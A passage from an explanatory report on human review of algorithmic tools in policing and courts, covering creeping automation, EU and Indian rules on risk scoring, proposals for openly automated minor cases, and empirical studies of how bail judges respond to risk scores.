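Critics also argue that these pressures build up over time. In *creeping automation*, real influence over decisions gradually shifts to software while the formal rule on who decides stays the same. This could happen under a lead-only rule for face matches as follows.

In the first year, a constable in Reading who receives a match from the software looks for the suspect's car on the roadside cameras and talks to the neighbours before she arrests anyone. Most of the matches turn out to be right, and the extra work begins to feel like a formality. Her managers notice that cases with a match close quickly, so they give each constable more of them. She now skips the neighbours unless something looks odd. New recruits learn the job from her and her colleagues rather than from the guidance. After a few years, a constable who gets a match and doesn't make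 an arrest has to explain herself to the sergeant.

Under the guidance, a match is still only a lead. No one ever proposed letting the software choose whom to arrest, so there was never an occasion to object.

Sharp expects something similar in the courts. In her lecture she described a "gradual drift" from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised risk scores and finally to standardised decisions. She attributes this drift to how institutions buy and evaluate the tools. If efficiency is their main criterion, she said, managers' objectives may come to override judges' constitutional role, even though every judge remains formally independent.

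The constable in Reading is invented, but COMPAS did move beyond its original purpose, from corrections work to the sentencing of Eric Loomis. The limits that followed in *Loomis* suggest that an appeal can check this kind of expanded use, but a suspect who never learns about a face match cannot challenge it.

One case can't show how common creeping automation is. To measure it, a police force would need several years of records showing how much independent evidence its officers had at each arrest. British forces don't even record their face searches consistently, as the inspectorate found.

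### What the experiments measure

Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes an AI system sound safe because a human is somewhere in the process. They object in particular to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, a machine's sensors measure what has happened, a controller responds, and the sensors measure the effect. A human supervisor who joins this loop can see a mistake and correct it. Decision systems usually lack this feedback. For example, a judge who refuses bail doesn't find out whether the defendant would have behaved well.

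People who hold this view would therefore ask anyone who advertises a human in the loop what effect that person has and what the evidence is. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did well at creating things but badly at making decisions. When the AI was better than the people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own.

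These findings are a problem for anyone who relies on human review to catch errors, but they don't show that people defer to software. If reviewers had approved everything, the combination would have done exactly as well as the AI alone. It did worse, so reviewers must have changed some of the outputs, and on balance their changes did harm. Critics sometimes confuse excessive deference, which hands authority to the software, with bad intervention, in which reviewers keep their authority but misuse it. Both can happen in the same office if officials approve wrong outputs and overturn correct ones.

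The review also uses a demanding standard, since an official working with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than an unaided official. The comparison with an unaided official is more useful for a court that doesn't intend to let software decide by itself.

Most of the other mechanisms have less direct support. Anchoring is well established in psychology, but the classic experiment used a wheel, not a risk score. The workload argument is mostly arithmetic, and its strength depends on how many outputs officials receive. The arguments about blame and skill have little evidence behind them so far. Studies of courts count against the critics' view, because the research review *Man and machine* found that risk scores have a very modest effect at most.

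### Following an accurate tool

Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, a tool gets 95 right and an official working alone would get 80 right. If she always follows the tool, five people suffer from a mistake instead of 20. If she overrides ten outputs at random to show her independence, she can expect about 14 mistakes. Overriding reduces mistakes only if more than half of the outputs she overrides are wrong. An official who knows this and follows the tool is behaving sensibly, and it would be odd to accuse her of abdicating.

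In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto show some sympathy with this reply. They warn that human oversight can become an empty formality. They say the EU's AI Act gives overseers almost superhuman duties, from detecting faults to deciding when to stop a system, and that people who don't understand a system can easily become rubber stamps. But they also criticise the assumption that human judgment is better, because lawmakers who trust people merely for being human may preserve bad habits and pass up well-designed automation that would improve on them.

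The reply is sound within limits, but it depends on the 95% figure, and police and courts often have no such figure for their own area and the people they deal with. Accuracy is also not enough if the tool answers a different question from the one the official has to decide. A face match may correctly identify Dolan as the man in the picture, but the constable still has to consider whether the picture shows a robbery and whether an arrest is necessary. Even with a perfect forecast of reoffending, the judge would have to decide how much risk justifies locking someone up.

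It also matters why the official follows the tool. One officer accepts every match because she has seen the test results and knows when the software tends to fail, while another does so because he has only two minutes for each. Their records may look identical for years. But if the software gets worse, perhaps after an update or a change in the similarity threshold, only the first officer will stop relying on it.

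## The views that would ban some uses or automate others openly

If no one can tell from the file whether an official checked the software's output or simply signed it, one response is to stop relying on the signature. Some people would ban the software from certain decisions. Others would let it decide minor cases openly and give anyone who objects a human judge. Both groups think "AI assists, a human decides" is the wrong rule for at least some decisions.

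### Why some people want a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that some outputs are unsafe no matter how carefully an official reads them. A judge given a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, for example, has nothing to check it against, even with hours to spend on it. More time, training and authority would turn nominal review into real review, but they wouldn't solve this problem.

Fair Trials, an organisation that campaigns for fair criminal justice, has pressed the EU to ban predictive policing. In *Law and Policy on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it reported finding no specific rules on AI in criminal justice in most of the European countries it studied. General laws can still stop a tool without anyone having to assess how well officers would review its results. Belgian police tested facial recognition at Brussels Airport and had to give it up because the law let them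 use intelligent cameras but not create the database they needed to compare faces.

D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, argues that a bail court must consider the person in front of it, the allegations and the material on the record. In a November 2026 speech, reported in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, he said that a probability score must never determine anyone's liberty. He accepts that a score may give a court some information about patterns, so his position is closer to *Loomis* than to a complete ban.

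### The EU ban and the word "solely"

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour. *EU AI Act unpacked 25*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the aim is for people to be judged on what they have actually done. A program that named Dolan as a likely robber because of his age, address and debts would probably break this rule.

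The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban does not cover all crime prediction. Forecasts of where burglaries will happen fall outside it because they assess places, not people. The Act also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime.

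The word "solely" leaves a larger gap. A supplier could add one fact about Dolan's behaviour, such as his arrest six years ago, and claim that the score no longer rests on profiling alone. That claim may fail, because profiling describes what the software does with personal data, not which data it uses, so an automated score that includes an old arrest would still be profiling. On the supplier's reading, almost any tool could avoid the ban with a small change. A regulator could test the claim by removing the extra fact and running the software again. If the scores barely change, the fact was included only for appearance.

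The European Commission's guidelines on the bans aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Suppliers may have withdrawn the worst tools, or regulators may not have looked for them. Tools that aren't banned may still face the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

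### India's draft rules for courts

In June 2026, an Indian court committee proposed a broader ban in the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026*. Courts could not use AI to score anyone's risk "for any purpose", including to assess bail, flight risk, reoffending or the credibility of a witness. The ban would have no exception for human review. The Chief Justice could relax most of the other rules by giving written reasons, but could not relax this ban.

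For other questions in a case, including the sentence, the same draft allows AI to advise but requires a judge to evaluate the advice independently. It therefore treats human review as adequate for nearly everything except risk scores.

Some rules in India's draft regulations weaken human review of AI outputs. An officer who uses an AI output must take reasonable care to verify it, but may skip this step by recording a reason. Courts must also presume in favour of adopting AI and give written reasons for refusing or restricting a tool. Mondaq's *Critical Analysis Of India's Draft Regulations* (2026) calls this presumption a reversal of the usual precautionary approach. It also argues that the draft declares human primacy but does not adequately address automation bias.

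The judges who would review AI output are already busy. Chandrachud said that the average district judge handles about 2,200 cases and that India has roughly 15 judges per million people. The country's Law Commission recommended 50 per million in 1987. Chandrachud also warned that a real judgment with one invented paragraph will pass every casual check. Heavy caseloads and errors that are hard to spot support keeping risk scores away from these judges, but they also cast doubt on how well the judges could review the AI translations and summaries that the draft permits.

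The Indian rules are not yet in force. The committee extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July, according to a notice from the Supreme Court of India (2026). Chief Justice Surya Kant still called them draft regulations on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). On 28 November Chandrachud was still suggesting improvements to make before the court finalises them. Each High Court's chief justice would then have to bring them into force separately, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026), so a defendant in Delhi might have the protection before one in Patna.

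### Getting round a ban

The Indian draft defines risk scoring as giving a person a number or category that estimates how likely they are to do something in future. A supplier could replace "high risk" with a short paragraph saying that the defendant missed two court dates and has moved house twice since January. The paragraph contains no score, but a judge would still understand it to mean that the defendant is high risk. Another clause bans AI that predicts or infers a person's future conduct, and it may cover such a paragraph. The supplier would answer that the paragraph only lists past facts, and that the draft allows courts to use AI to summarise documents.

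The definition of AI leaves another gap, since it describes systems that learn and infer from data. Some American bail tools are checklists that a clerk could fill in by hand, adding points for facts such as a missed court date. These arguably aren't AI under the draft, but they would give the judge the same kind of number. The rules also govern only the work of courts, so the police might calculate a score themselves and mention it when they oppose bail.

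Despite these gaps, a ban is easier to enforce in one respect, because a defence lawyer would only have to show that the court used a score. Eric Loomis had to argue about how much a score had influenced his judge, who said that it had made no difference. The lawyer would still have to find out about the score, and the draft helps by requiring each court to keep a register of its AI tools and to tell the parties when one materially assists with their case. The draft helps less with checking the tools, because the courts would audit them in-house, while Chandrachud wants independent audits.

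A ban also has a drawback, because it removes the score without improving the judge's own predictions. If a tool predicts missed court dates better than a judge with 2,200 cases, a ban will keep some defendants in jail who could safely have gone home. Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody should lose their liberty because of statistics about other people, however accurate. This is a moral claim, so no accuracy test can refute it. But the same objection applies equally to a judge who refuses bail because, in her experience, young men without jobs tend to abscond.

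### Letting software decide minor cases

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the former head of civil justice, worries about what happens when human judges become too slow and expensive compared with machines. His usual example is injury compensation. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) suggested that a claimant might prefer to have AI set the damages on well-established principles rather than wait two years for a judge to award much the same sum. He said this would be even more attractive if the claimant could appeal to a human judge.

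In the same speech Vos asked whether the law should allow judges simply to endorse an AI's advice, since checking it in every case would take so much time and money. His question leads to an argument for open automation, though he did not call such endorsement dishonest. If the judge is only going to sign, the claimant gets a machine's decision with a judge's name on it and has no reason to ask for anything else. A court that automates openly can tell the claimant that software made the decision, publish how often the software is wrong and offer a hearing.

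In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) expects courts to start by using such software only where the parties agree. He says people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after a careful debate and new legislation. He also wants human judges to make the final decisions on appeal about people's basic legal rights. The government may use AI to calculate a pension, for example, but a court is the last place where the pensioner can challenge the result. Lord Briggs, another senior judge, has suggested that there may be a threshold below which litigants would accept a decision by AI, according to *AI and Justice*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of both men's speeches.

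These proposals concern civil disputes and would be hard to extend to bail or sentencing. Vos himself points out that sentencing often involves discretion and has no single right answer. In some experiments, he says, machines produced equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions. Speeding fines are better suited to automation because a camera measures the speed, the law sets the limit, and a driver who disputes the offence can go to court. Vos remembers a school debate in which most people thought the public would never accept speed cameras.

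Human rights law may rule out machine judges. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos thinks an AI probably doesn't qualify, though he sees arguments on both sides. But a ban on machine judges would not relieve the pressure he sees on courts to approve AI advice, so it could lead to more human review in name only.

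### What Estonia actually does

Estonia's justice ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge, although people who discuss automated courts often say the country has a "robot judge". The story spread after *Wired* reported in 2019 that the ministry wanted one for claims under €7,000. Estonian courts use AI for transcription, document analysis and anonymisation, according to an editorial in *Business Standard*.

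Estonia has a fast electronic procedure for small debts, called the payment order. The creditor fills in a standard form, and the court sends the debtor a proposal to pay without hearing evidence on whether the debt is real. If the debtor objects in time, the fast procedure stops and the creditor can pursue the claim in the ordinary way. If the debtor does nothing, the court issues an order that the creditor can enforce. Software handles much of the process, but it applies fixed rules to the forms and does not decide who is right.

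The procedure is still a useful model for open automation, because nobody pretends that a judge has considered each debt. Debtors rely on their right to object for protection.

### People who don't object

A right to a human judge protects only those who use it. Suppose a court lets software decide 1,000 cases and 50 of the decisions are wrong. If one in five of the people affected by those errors asks for a judge, the other 40 are left with the wrong result. Some may not have understood the court's letter, or may have been afraid of the cost. The court could easily assume that they were satisfied because they didn't ask. To estimate how many uncontested decisions were wrong, it could have judges decide a random sample of those cases again and compare the results.

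Vos notes that appeal courts don't overturn a decision merely because they would have reached a different conclusion on the facts. This makes sense when the first judge heard the witnesses, but software's decisions don't warrant the same deference. Someone who objects to a machine's decision should get a fresh hearing, ideally from a judge who hasn't seen the machine's answer and so can't be influenced by it.

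Consent may be weaker than it sounds. Vos expects parties to accept the software automatically once they realise how much faster and cheaper it is. But a claimant who can't work and needs the money now has little real choice if a human judge would take two years.

### Where the four views disagree

Critics of reserving the final decision for a human expect officials to defer to software, while supporters don't. The argument that open automation is more honest depends on the critics being right about minor cases, since a judge's signature is worth keeping if she really checks the software's output. The case for banning risk scores depends less on whether officials defer, because its supporters object to the scores themselves, though a ban will change few decisions if judges mostly ignore the scores.

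The four views also differ over software's influence before the decision. The critics stress it, while supporters of the reserved decision mostly leave it aside. A ban on risk scores or a right to a judge does little for someone whom software has put at the top of a list for investigation, since there may be no decision yet to challenge. The Belgian restriction on databases applies earlier, before the police have identified anyone.

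These views also need different things from the law. If a signature is enough to make a decision count as human, an agency can avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by having an official sign each one. It will then face more legal trouble for automating openly than for nominal review. If the law requires someone to have really considered the case, people can challenge decisions that officials sign in bulk.

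Finally, they disagree about whether anyone can write and enforce conditions for AI use. Supporters of bans think forbidding a tool is easier than defining a proper review, but the trouble with the word "solely" shows that bans need careful drafting too. Open automation needs rules on consent, testing and fresh hearings. Those who would leave the final decision to an official have to specify how much time and information the official needs, and someone has to check that officials get both even when there is a backlog.

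## Do judges and officers follow risk scores?

Most research on whether officials follow risk scores comes from American bail courts. Officials there who see a score make decisions that match it somewhat more often than those who don't see it, but they still reject its recommendation in a quarter to more than half of cases. There is much less evidence on police officers and prison staff, and most of it consists of agreement rates, which can be very misleading.

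### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose software gives a yes-or-no answer in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Two officials review its answers, and each overrides 60.

One of them reads the files carefully. She corrects 50 of the 100 errors but also overrides 10 correct answers, so 60 decisions end up wrong.

Her colleague has heard that managers worry about rubber-stamping, so he picks 60 answers at random and reverses them. Since one answer in ten is wrong, he can expect to correct six errors and spoil 54 right answers. Together with the 94 errors he misses, that makes 148 wrong decisions.

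| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Wrong decisions | Agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 50 | 10 | 60 | 94% |
| Careless | 6 | 54 | 148 | 94% |
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The attentive reviewer and the careless one both agree with the software 94% of the time, so a manager who knows only that figure can't tell them apart. The careless reviewer does more harm than someone who signs everything without reading it.

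An agreement rate also doesn't show what the official would have decided alone. If the attentive reviewer would have reached the same 940 answers without the software, it didn't influence her. To measure influence, researchers need similar cases in which officials didn't see the output. To find out whether the influence did any good, they also need to know what happened afterwards. This is hard with bail, because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if the court had released him.

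### The trial in Dane County

The first randomized trial of a risk score in a working court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to rate, from one to six, his risk of missing court and his risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A local formula then turns these ratings into a recommendation.

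*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai and his co-authors, describes an experiment with the PSA. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined, in effect at random, whether the official at the first hearing saw the PSA. The official could accept, change or ignore the recommendation, and always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

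The officials whom the researchers often call "judges" were court commissioners. They chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay before leaving. When a commissioner saw the PSA, so did the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases where they didn't see it and 75.5% of cases where they did. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is probably not due to chance. It means the PSA changed at least one decision in 18.

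Most of the 75.5% agreement between the commissioners and the PSA would have occurred without deference, because the commissioners wanted to release most people and the PSA recommended releasing most people.

The effect was larger for some defendants. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), gives results for defendants who scored five out of six for new crime. Commissioners gave 58% of these defendants a signature bond when they didn't see the score and 45% when they did. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

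Giving the commissioner the PSA made no measurable difference to what defendants did. When the commissioner had the PSA, police arrested 28% of defendants for a new offence before their cases ended, compared with 27% when the commissioner didn't have it. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial fairness.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then tested whether the PSA had made the commissioners better at choosing whom to release. They couldn't calculate the commissioners' error rate with or without the PSA, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because the PSA was provided at random, they could estimate how much the two error rates differed, and they found no meaningful difference.

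They also estimated how the PSA would have done alone. It would have made more mistakes than the commissioners about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without it. Replacing the commissioners with a large language model also gave worse results. So the commissioners seem to have been right not to follow the PSA more often, whatever their reasons were.

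Griffin and colleagues offer two guesses about why outcomes stayed the same. The PSA may have sorted people poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores for the risk of missing court did so only a little more often than those with low scores. Or bail itself may have little effect, since they estimate that cash bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime through bail, and the lack of improvement is weak evidence about how well the commissioners used the PSA.

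The trial is limited because it covered a single county. It may also have underestimated the PSA's effect, because it randomized cases rather than commissioners. The same commissioner might see the PSA in one case and not in the next, and one who had learned what it usually recommends could apply that knowledge in both.

The effect of risk scores also depends on officials' individual habits. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examines how this changes the estimated average effect. A trial measures how its participants responded to a score, so the results might differ in a court with different officials.

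### Utah, where nobody argues

A hearing may make officials less likely to defer to a risk score, because a lawyer can point out what the score misses. A newer trial in Utah partly tests this idea. Judges in four counties make the first bail decision online from paper files, without a hearing or input from either side. The file contains the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the judge can look up the defendant's criminal record.

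Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 first arrests from this trial. Chance decided which defendants' files included the PSA.

Utah's judges released far fewer defendants without cash bail than the PSA recommended. When it recommended release without cash bail, judges released about 20% of defendants if they couldn't see the recommendation and about 28% if they could. When it recommended against release, seeing the recommendation made almost no difference, with judges releasing 15% without it and 16% with it. Overall, seeing the recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched it from about 42% to 48%.

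These percentages come from simple arithmetic on the trial's raw counts, and the paper mainly presents a statistical method. But with nearly 5,000 cases in each group, the rise in releases is unlikely to be due to chance.

Utah's judges went against the recommendation in more than half of all cases, even when it was in the file and nobody was there to argue, so a hearing can't be the only thing that keeps judges from deferring. Agreement with the recommendation also rose by about six points, as it did in Dane County. In Dane County, commissioners used cash bail more where the PSA recommended it and less where it didn't, so the overall share of signature bonds hardly changed. Utah's judges moved almost entirely towards release.

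One prediction is that officials who fear blame will follow high scores more often than low ones. Results from Dane County partly support this. Commissioners' use of cash bail rose from 43% to 52% in cases where the PSA recommended it, while their use of signature bonds rose from 85% to 89% where it recommended those. Signature bonds had less room to increase, though, because commissioners already used them in most of those cases. In Utah, only the recommendations to release had a visible effect, so fear of blame can't fully explain how officials respond to scores.

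Whether Utah's courts are better off with the PSA depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues show that decisions made with the PSA look better the more harm one thinks cash bail does, because those decisions are more lenient.

They also point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the court releases him without conditions, but not whether bail would change this. Bail would make no difference to some defendants, whether or not they would offend. A judge may therefore believe that a defendant is high-risk and still see no use in demanding cash. The agreement rate counts this as a rejection of the software, even though the judge accepts its prediction.

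### What happened when Kentucky and Virginia adopted scores

Kentucky had used risk scores for decades before a 2011 law required judges to consider them. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, studied what happened after the law passed. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, according to a brief on her study from the American Constitution Society (2018), a network of progressive lawyers. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share would have risen by 37 points instead of four.

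Virginia introduced a score for sentencing in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, another economist, found that it had little effect on how many people went to prison. In a summary on its blog, *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018), the American Judges Association stresses that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. An average effect near zero can therefore include judges who follow the score closely and others who ignore it.

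*Man and machine* reports that Stevenson and Doleac also found that the score's influence in Virginia fell over time. This is the best evidence so far against creeping automation, the idea that a tool's influence grows as officials get used to it. But the evidence covers one tool in one state, and many of the judges had presumably sentenced offenders for years without it. The score's influence might change differently in a court whose judges had never worked without one.

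Both states' results rest on comparisons of periods or groups that may differ in other ways, unlike the two trials. Such comparisons can mislead. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, by the American research organisation MDRC, found that more defendants went free before trial after another reform, but most of the change in release conditions came at a step before anyone had completed the PSA report. The information in the report could have had at most a small effect on judges, yet anyone who simply compared the periods before and after the reform would have attributed the change to that information.

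### A recommendation has its own effect

Courts often introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to know which one officials respond to. But in Kentucky, judges already had the scores when the recommendations were introduced. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores.

The state's tool was a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points. Up to five points meant low risk, six to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Within a day of the booking, a court employee called the judge and described the case, and the judge set bail within minutes. The employee could mention the risk level but didn't have to. The points stayed the same after June 2011, but the employee now had to report the level, and the law recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.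 It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change, using high-risk cases as a control group. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions not to require money rose by about 50%. Part of this rise could have come from judges learning risk levels they hadn't been told before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the change, and corrected for the rest. After this correction, the recommendation alone accounted for a rise of 30–40% among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

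Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. A judge could see that these defendants were low-risk without hearing a score.

Albright's 50% rise and Stevenson's four points measure different things. Albright counted decisions not to require money, while Stevenson counted people who got out, and many defendants who are required to pay bail do so and go home. The 50% rise also started from a low base. Before the law, judges set lenient bail in only 32% of cases, while the new recommendation called for it in about 90%. If lenient decisions rose by half from that level, the recommendation had a large effect, but judges still demanded money in about half of the cases where it advised against doing so.

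Albright thinks the recommendations worked by protecting judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended the release. Officials can also be blamed for departing from a risk assessment. Albright cites the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail went on to kill. Critics complained in part that the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

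The court records do not show what the judges were thinking, and in the official abstract Albright says only that the results fit a change in "the cost of certain decisions". Still, the results are better evidence for the blame argument than its critics or supporters had before. They also suggest that whoever sets the threshold for a recommendation has real power, even where judges can reject the recommendation with a couple of words such as "flight risk". Kentucky chose to recommend release for scores below 14, although a threshold of four would roughly have matched what judges were already doing.

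Kentucky used that checklist only from March 2011 to July 2013, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. The finding is more about the recommendation than the points used to produce it, so it may well apply to newer tools, but nobody has repeated the study with one.

### Which judges should override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city that had long used a risk algorithm. The judges responded to the algorithm, as release rates fell sharply at the score where its recommendation changed from release to detention. But they also overrode it often, for defendants with both high and low scores.

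The researchers tested whether the overrides helped by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 70 with the lowest scores. Her overrides helped if fewer of her 70 miss court or commit crimes than the algorithm's 70. Matching the release rates keeps a judge from looking worse merely because she is more lenient.

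The judge jailed some of the 70 people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They based the estimate on similar defendants whom other judges released. This is reasonable because cases in that city reach judges more or less at random.

One study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

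The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told from override rates which judges were helping. The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for serious violence. In a survey, the skilled judges reported putting more weight on mental health, drug problems and money. They were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

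The study covers one city and, according to *Man and machine*, only 62 judges, so the contrast between the two groups is suggestive at best. The method also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent missed court dates and new crimes, as the law there requires. A judge with another aim would look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues checked this in several ways, such as comparing defendants by race and by the seriousness of their charges, and got similar results.

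In Dane County, the PSA alone did worse than the commissioners, but this may not contradict Angelova and colleagues' finding, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues tested whether the algorithm ranks people better than a judge does, with the number of releases held constant. The Dane County study compared the commissioners' decisions with the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including a threshold that called for cash bail very often. A tool can rank people well and still recommend too much detention. Its quality may also differ between places, so a court can't tell from either study whether its judges should follow its tool.

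### No sign of over-reliance so far

The most complete account of this research is *Man and machine*, a March 2026 review by Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi of the University of Leuven. It finds that risk scores have little effect and concludes that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should calm fears of automation bias in the courts.

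The review has good grounds for its conclusion, which draws on the Dane County trial, the frequent overrides in several places and the decline of the score's influence in Virginia. In a laboratory study by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after receiving algorithmic advice. The review also cites an older analysis of 22 studies, which found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. That analysis rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

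These results are evidence against the claim that judges generally rubber-stamp risk scores. The results for Utah's judges, which came out after the review, add to that evidence.

The review incorrectly says that judges in Dane County who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. According to the trial's table, they followed it about 75% of the time, and 70% is the rate for judges who didn't see it. The mistake slightly understates the PSA's influence but doesn't affect the argument.

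The review is also narrower than its conclusion may suggest. It didn't search the literature systematically, and most of its studies are American. It doesn't discuss Albright's study, which found one of the larger effects, and it doesn't cover police officers or software that drafts documents or summarises cases. Nearly all the tools in it are simple statistical formulas of the kind courts have used for decades. The review found only one real example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A judge may find it easier to disregard a number on a form than a fluent paragraph about the defendant.

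Low average influence also doesn't rule out deference in some cases. If the PSA changed about one bail decision in 18 in Dane County, those changes may have come from careful reconsideration or from simply deferring to the score. The trial can't show which.

### Following the score when it suits

Under selective adherence, an official follows a risk score when it fits what she already believes and ignores it otherwise. She may override the score often enough to appear to be exercising independent judgment, but the score makes her prejudices seem more authoritative and never corrects them.

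According to *Man and machine*, Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges departed from risk scores in predictable ways. They were more lenient than the score recommended towards defendants with certain characteristics, such as age, marriage and employment, but they gave black defendants longer sentences. In Kentucky, judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, according to slides from an earlier version of Albright's paper. Neither finding proves prejudice, because judges also see facts that the score leaves out, and those facts may differ between the groups. But in both states, judges treated defendants differently even when the tool treated them alike.

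Ben Green, the critic of human oversight policies, tested this with the computer scientist Yiling Chen in 2019. Members of the public predicted how defendants would behave, some with an algorithm's advice and some without. Those with advice made better predictions than those without, but significantly worse ones than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but *Man and machine* reports that it affected the two groups differently when defendants were high-risk. The participants weren't judges and their predictions didn't decide whether anyone was jailed, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use an algorithm's advice than of what courts do.

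Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. They didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, which counts against automation bias. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated that experiment with more than 1,300 civil servants. The researchers suspect that officials had become more careful after a recent scandal in which Dutch tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused families of benefit fraud.

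Some judges also consider their reputation when deciding whether to follow a risk score. The American sociologist Sino Esthappan asked judges how they use the scores. Techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), which appears to be a repost of a news article about the research, reports that they often deferred to the score when a charge seemed to stem from poverty or addiction, and that they saw little danger to their reputation in those cases. One compared the job to calling "balls and strikes". If this is typical, judges rely on the score most where the public is least likely to notice a mistake. A secondhand account of interviews can't establish how common this is, but researchers could easily test it by comparing how often judges override the score for minor and serious charges.

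### Police and prison staff

The figures for police look very different. Spanish officers use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. They answer questions about the case, and the software proposes a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers reportedly keep about 95% of the levels it proposes. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, which can affect their chances of parole. Staff change about 3% of its ratings, according to press reports.

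These agreement rates are far higher than in any of the American courts, and critics often cite them as proof that officials defer. The critics may be right, but the worked example shows why the rates alone can't prove deference. An attentive officer with a fairly accurate tool and an officer who never reads the file could both agree with the tool 95% of the time.

VioGén's design makes its 95% figure even harder to interpret. Officers fill in the answers before the software calculates the risk level. An officer who believes a woman is in serious danger can describe her partner's threats accordingly, and the calculated level will then match his view because it is based on his own judgment. Officers can also reportedly raise a level but not lower it, so some who kept a level may have thought it too high. The figure also describes the version used before Spain introduced VioGén 2 in 2025.

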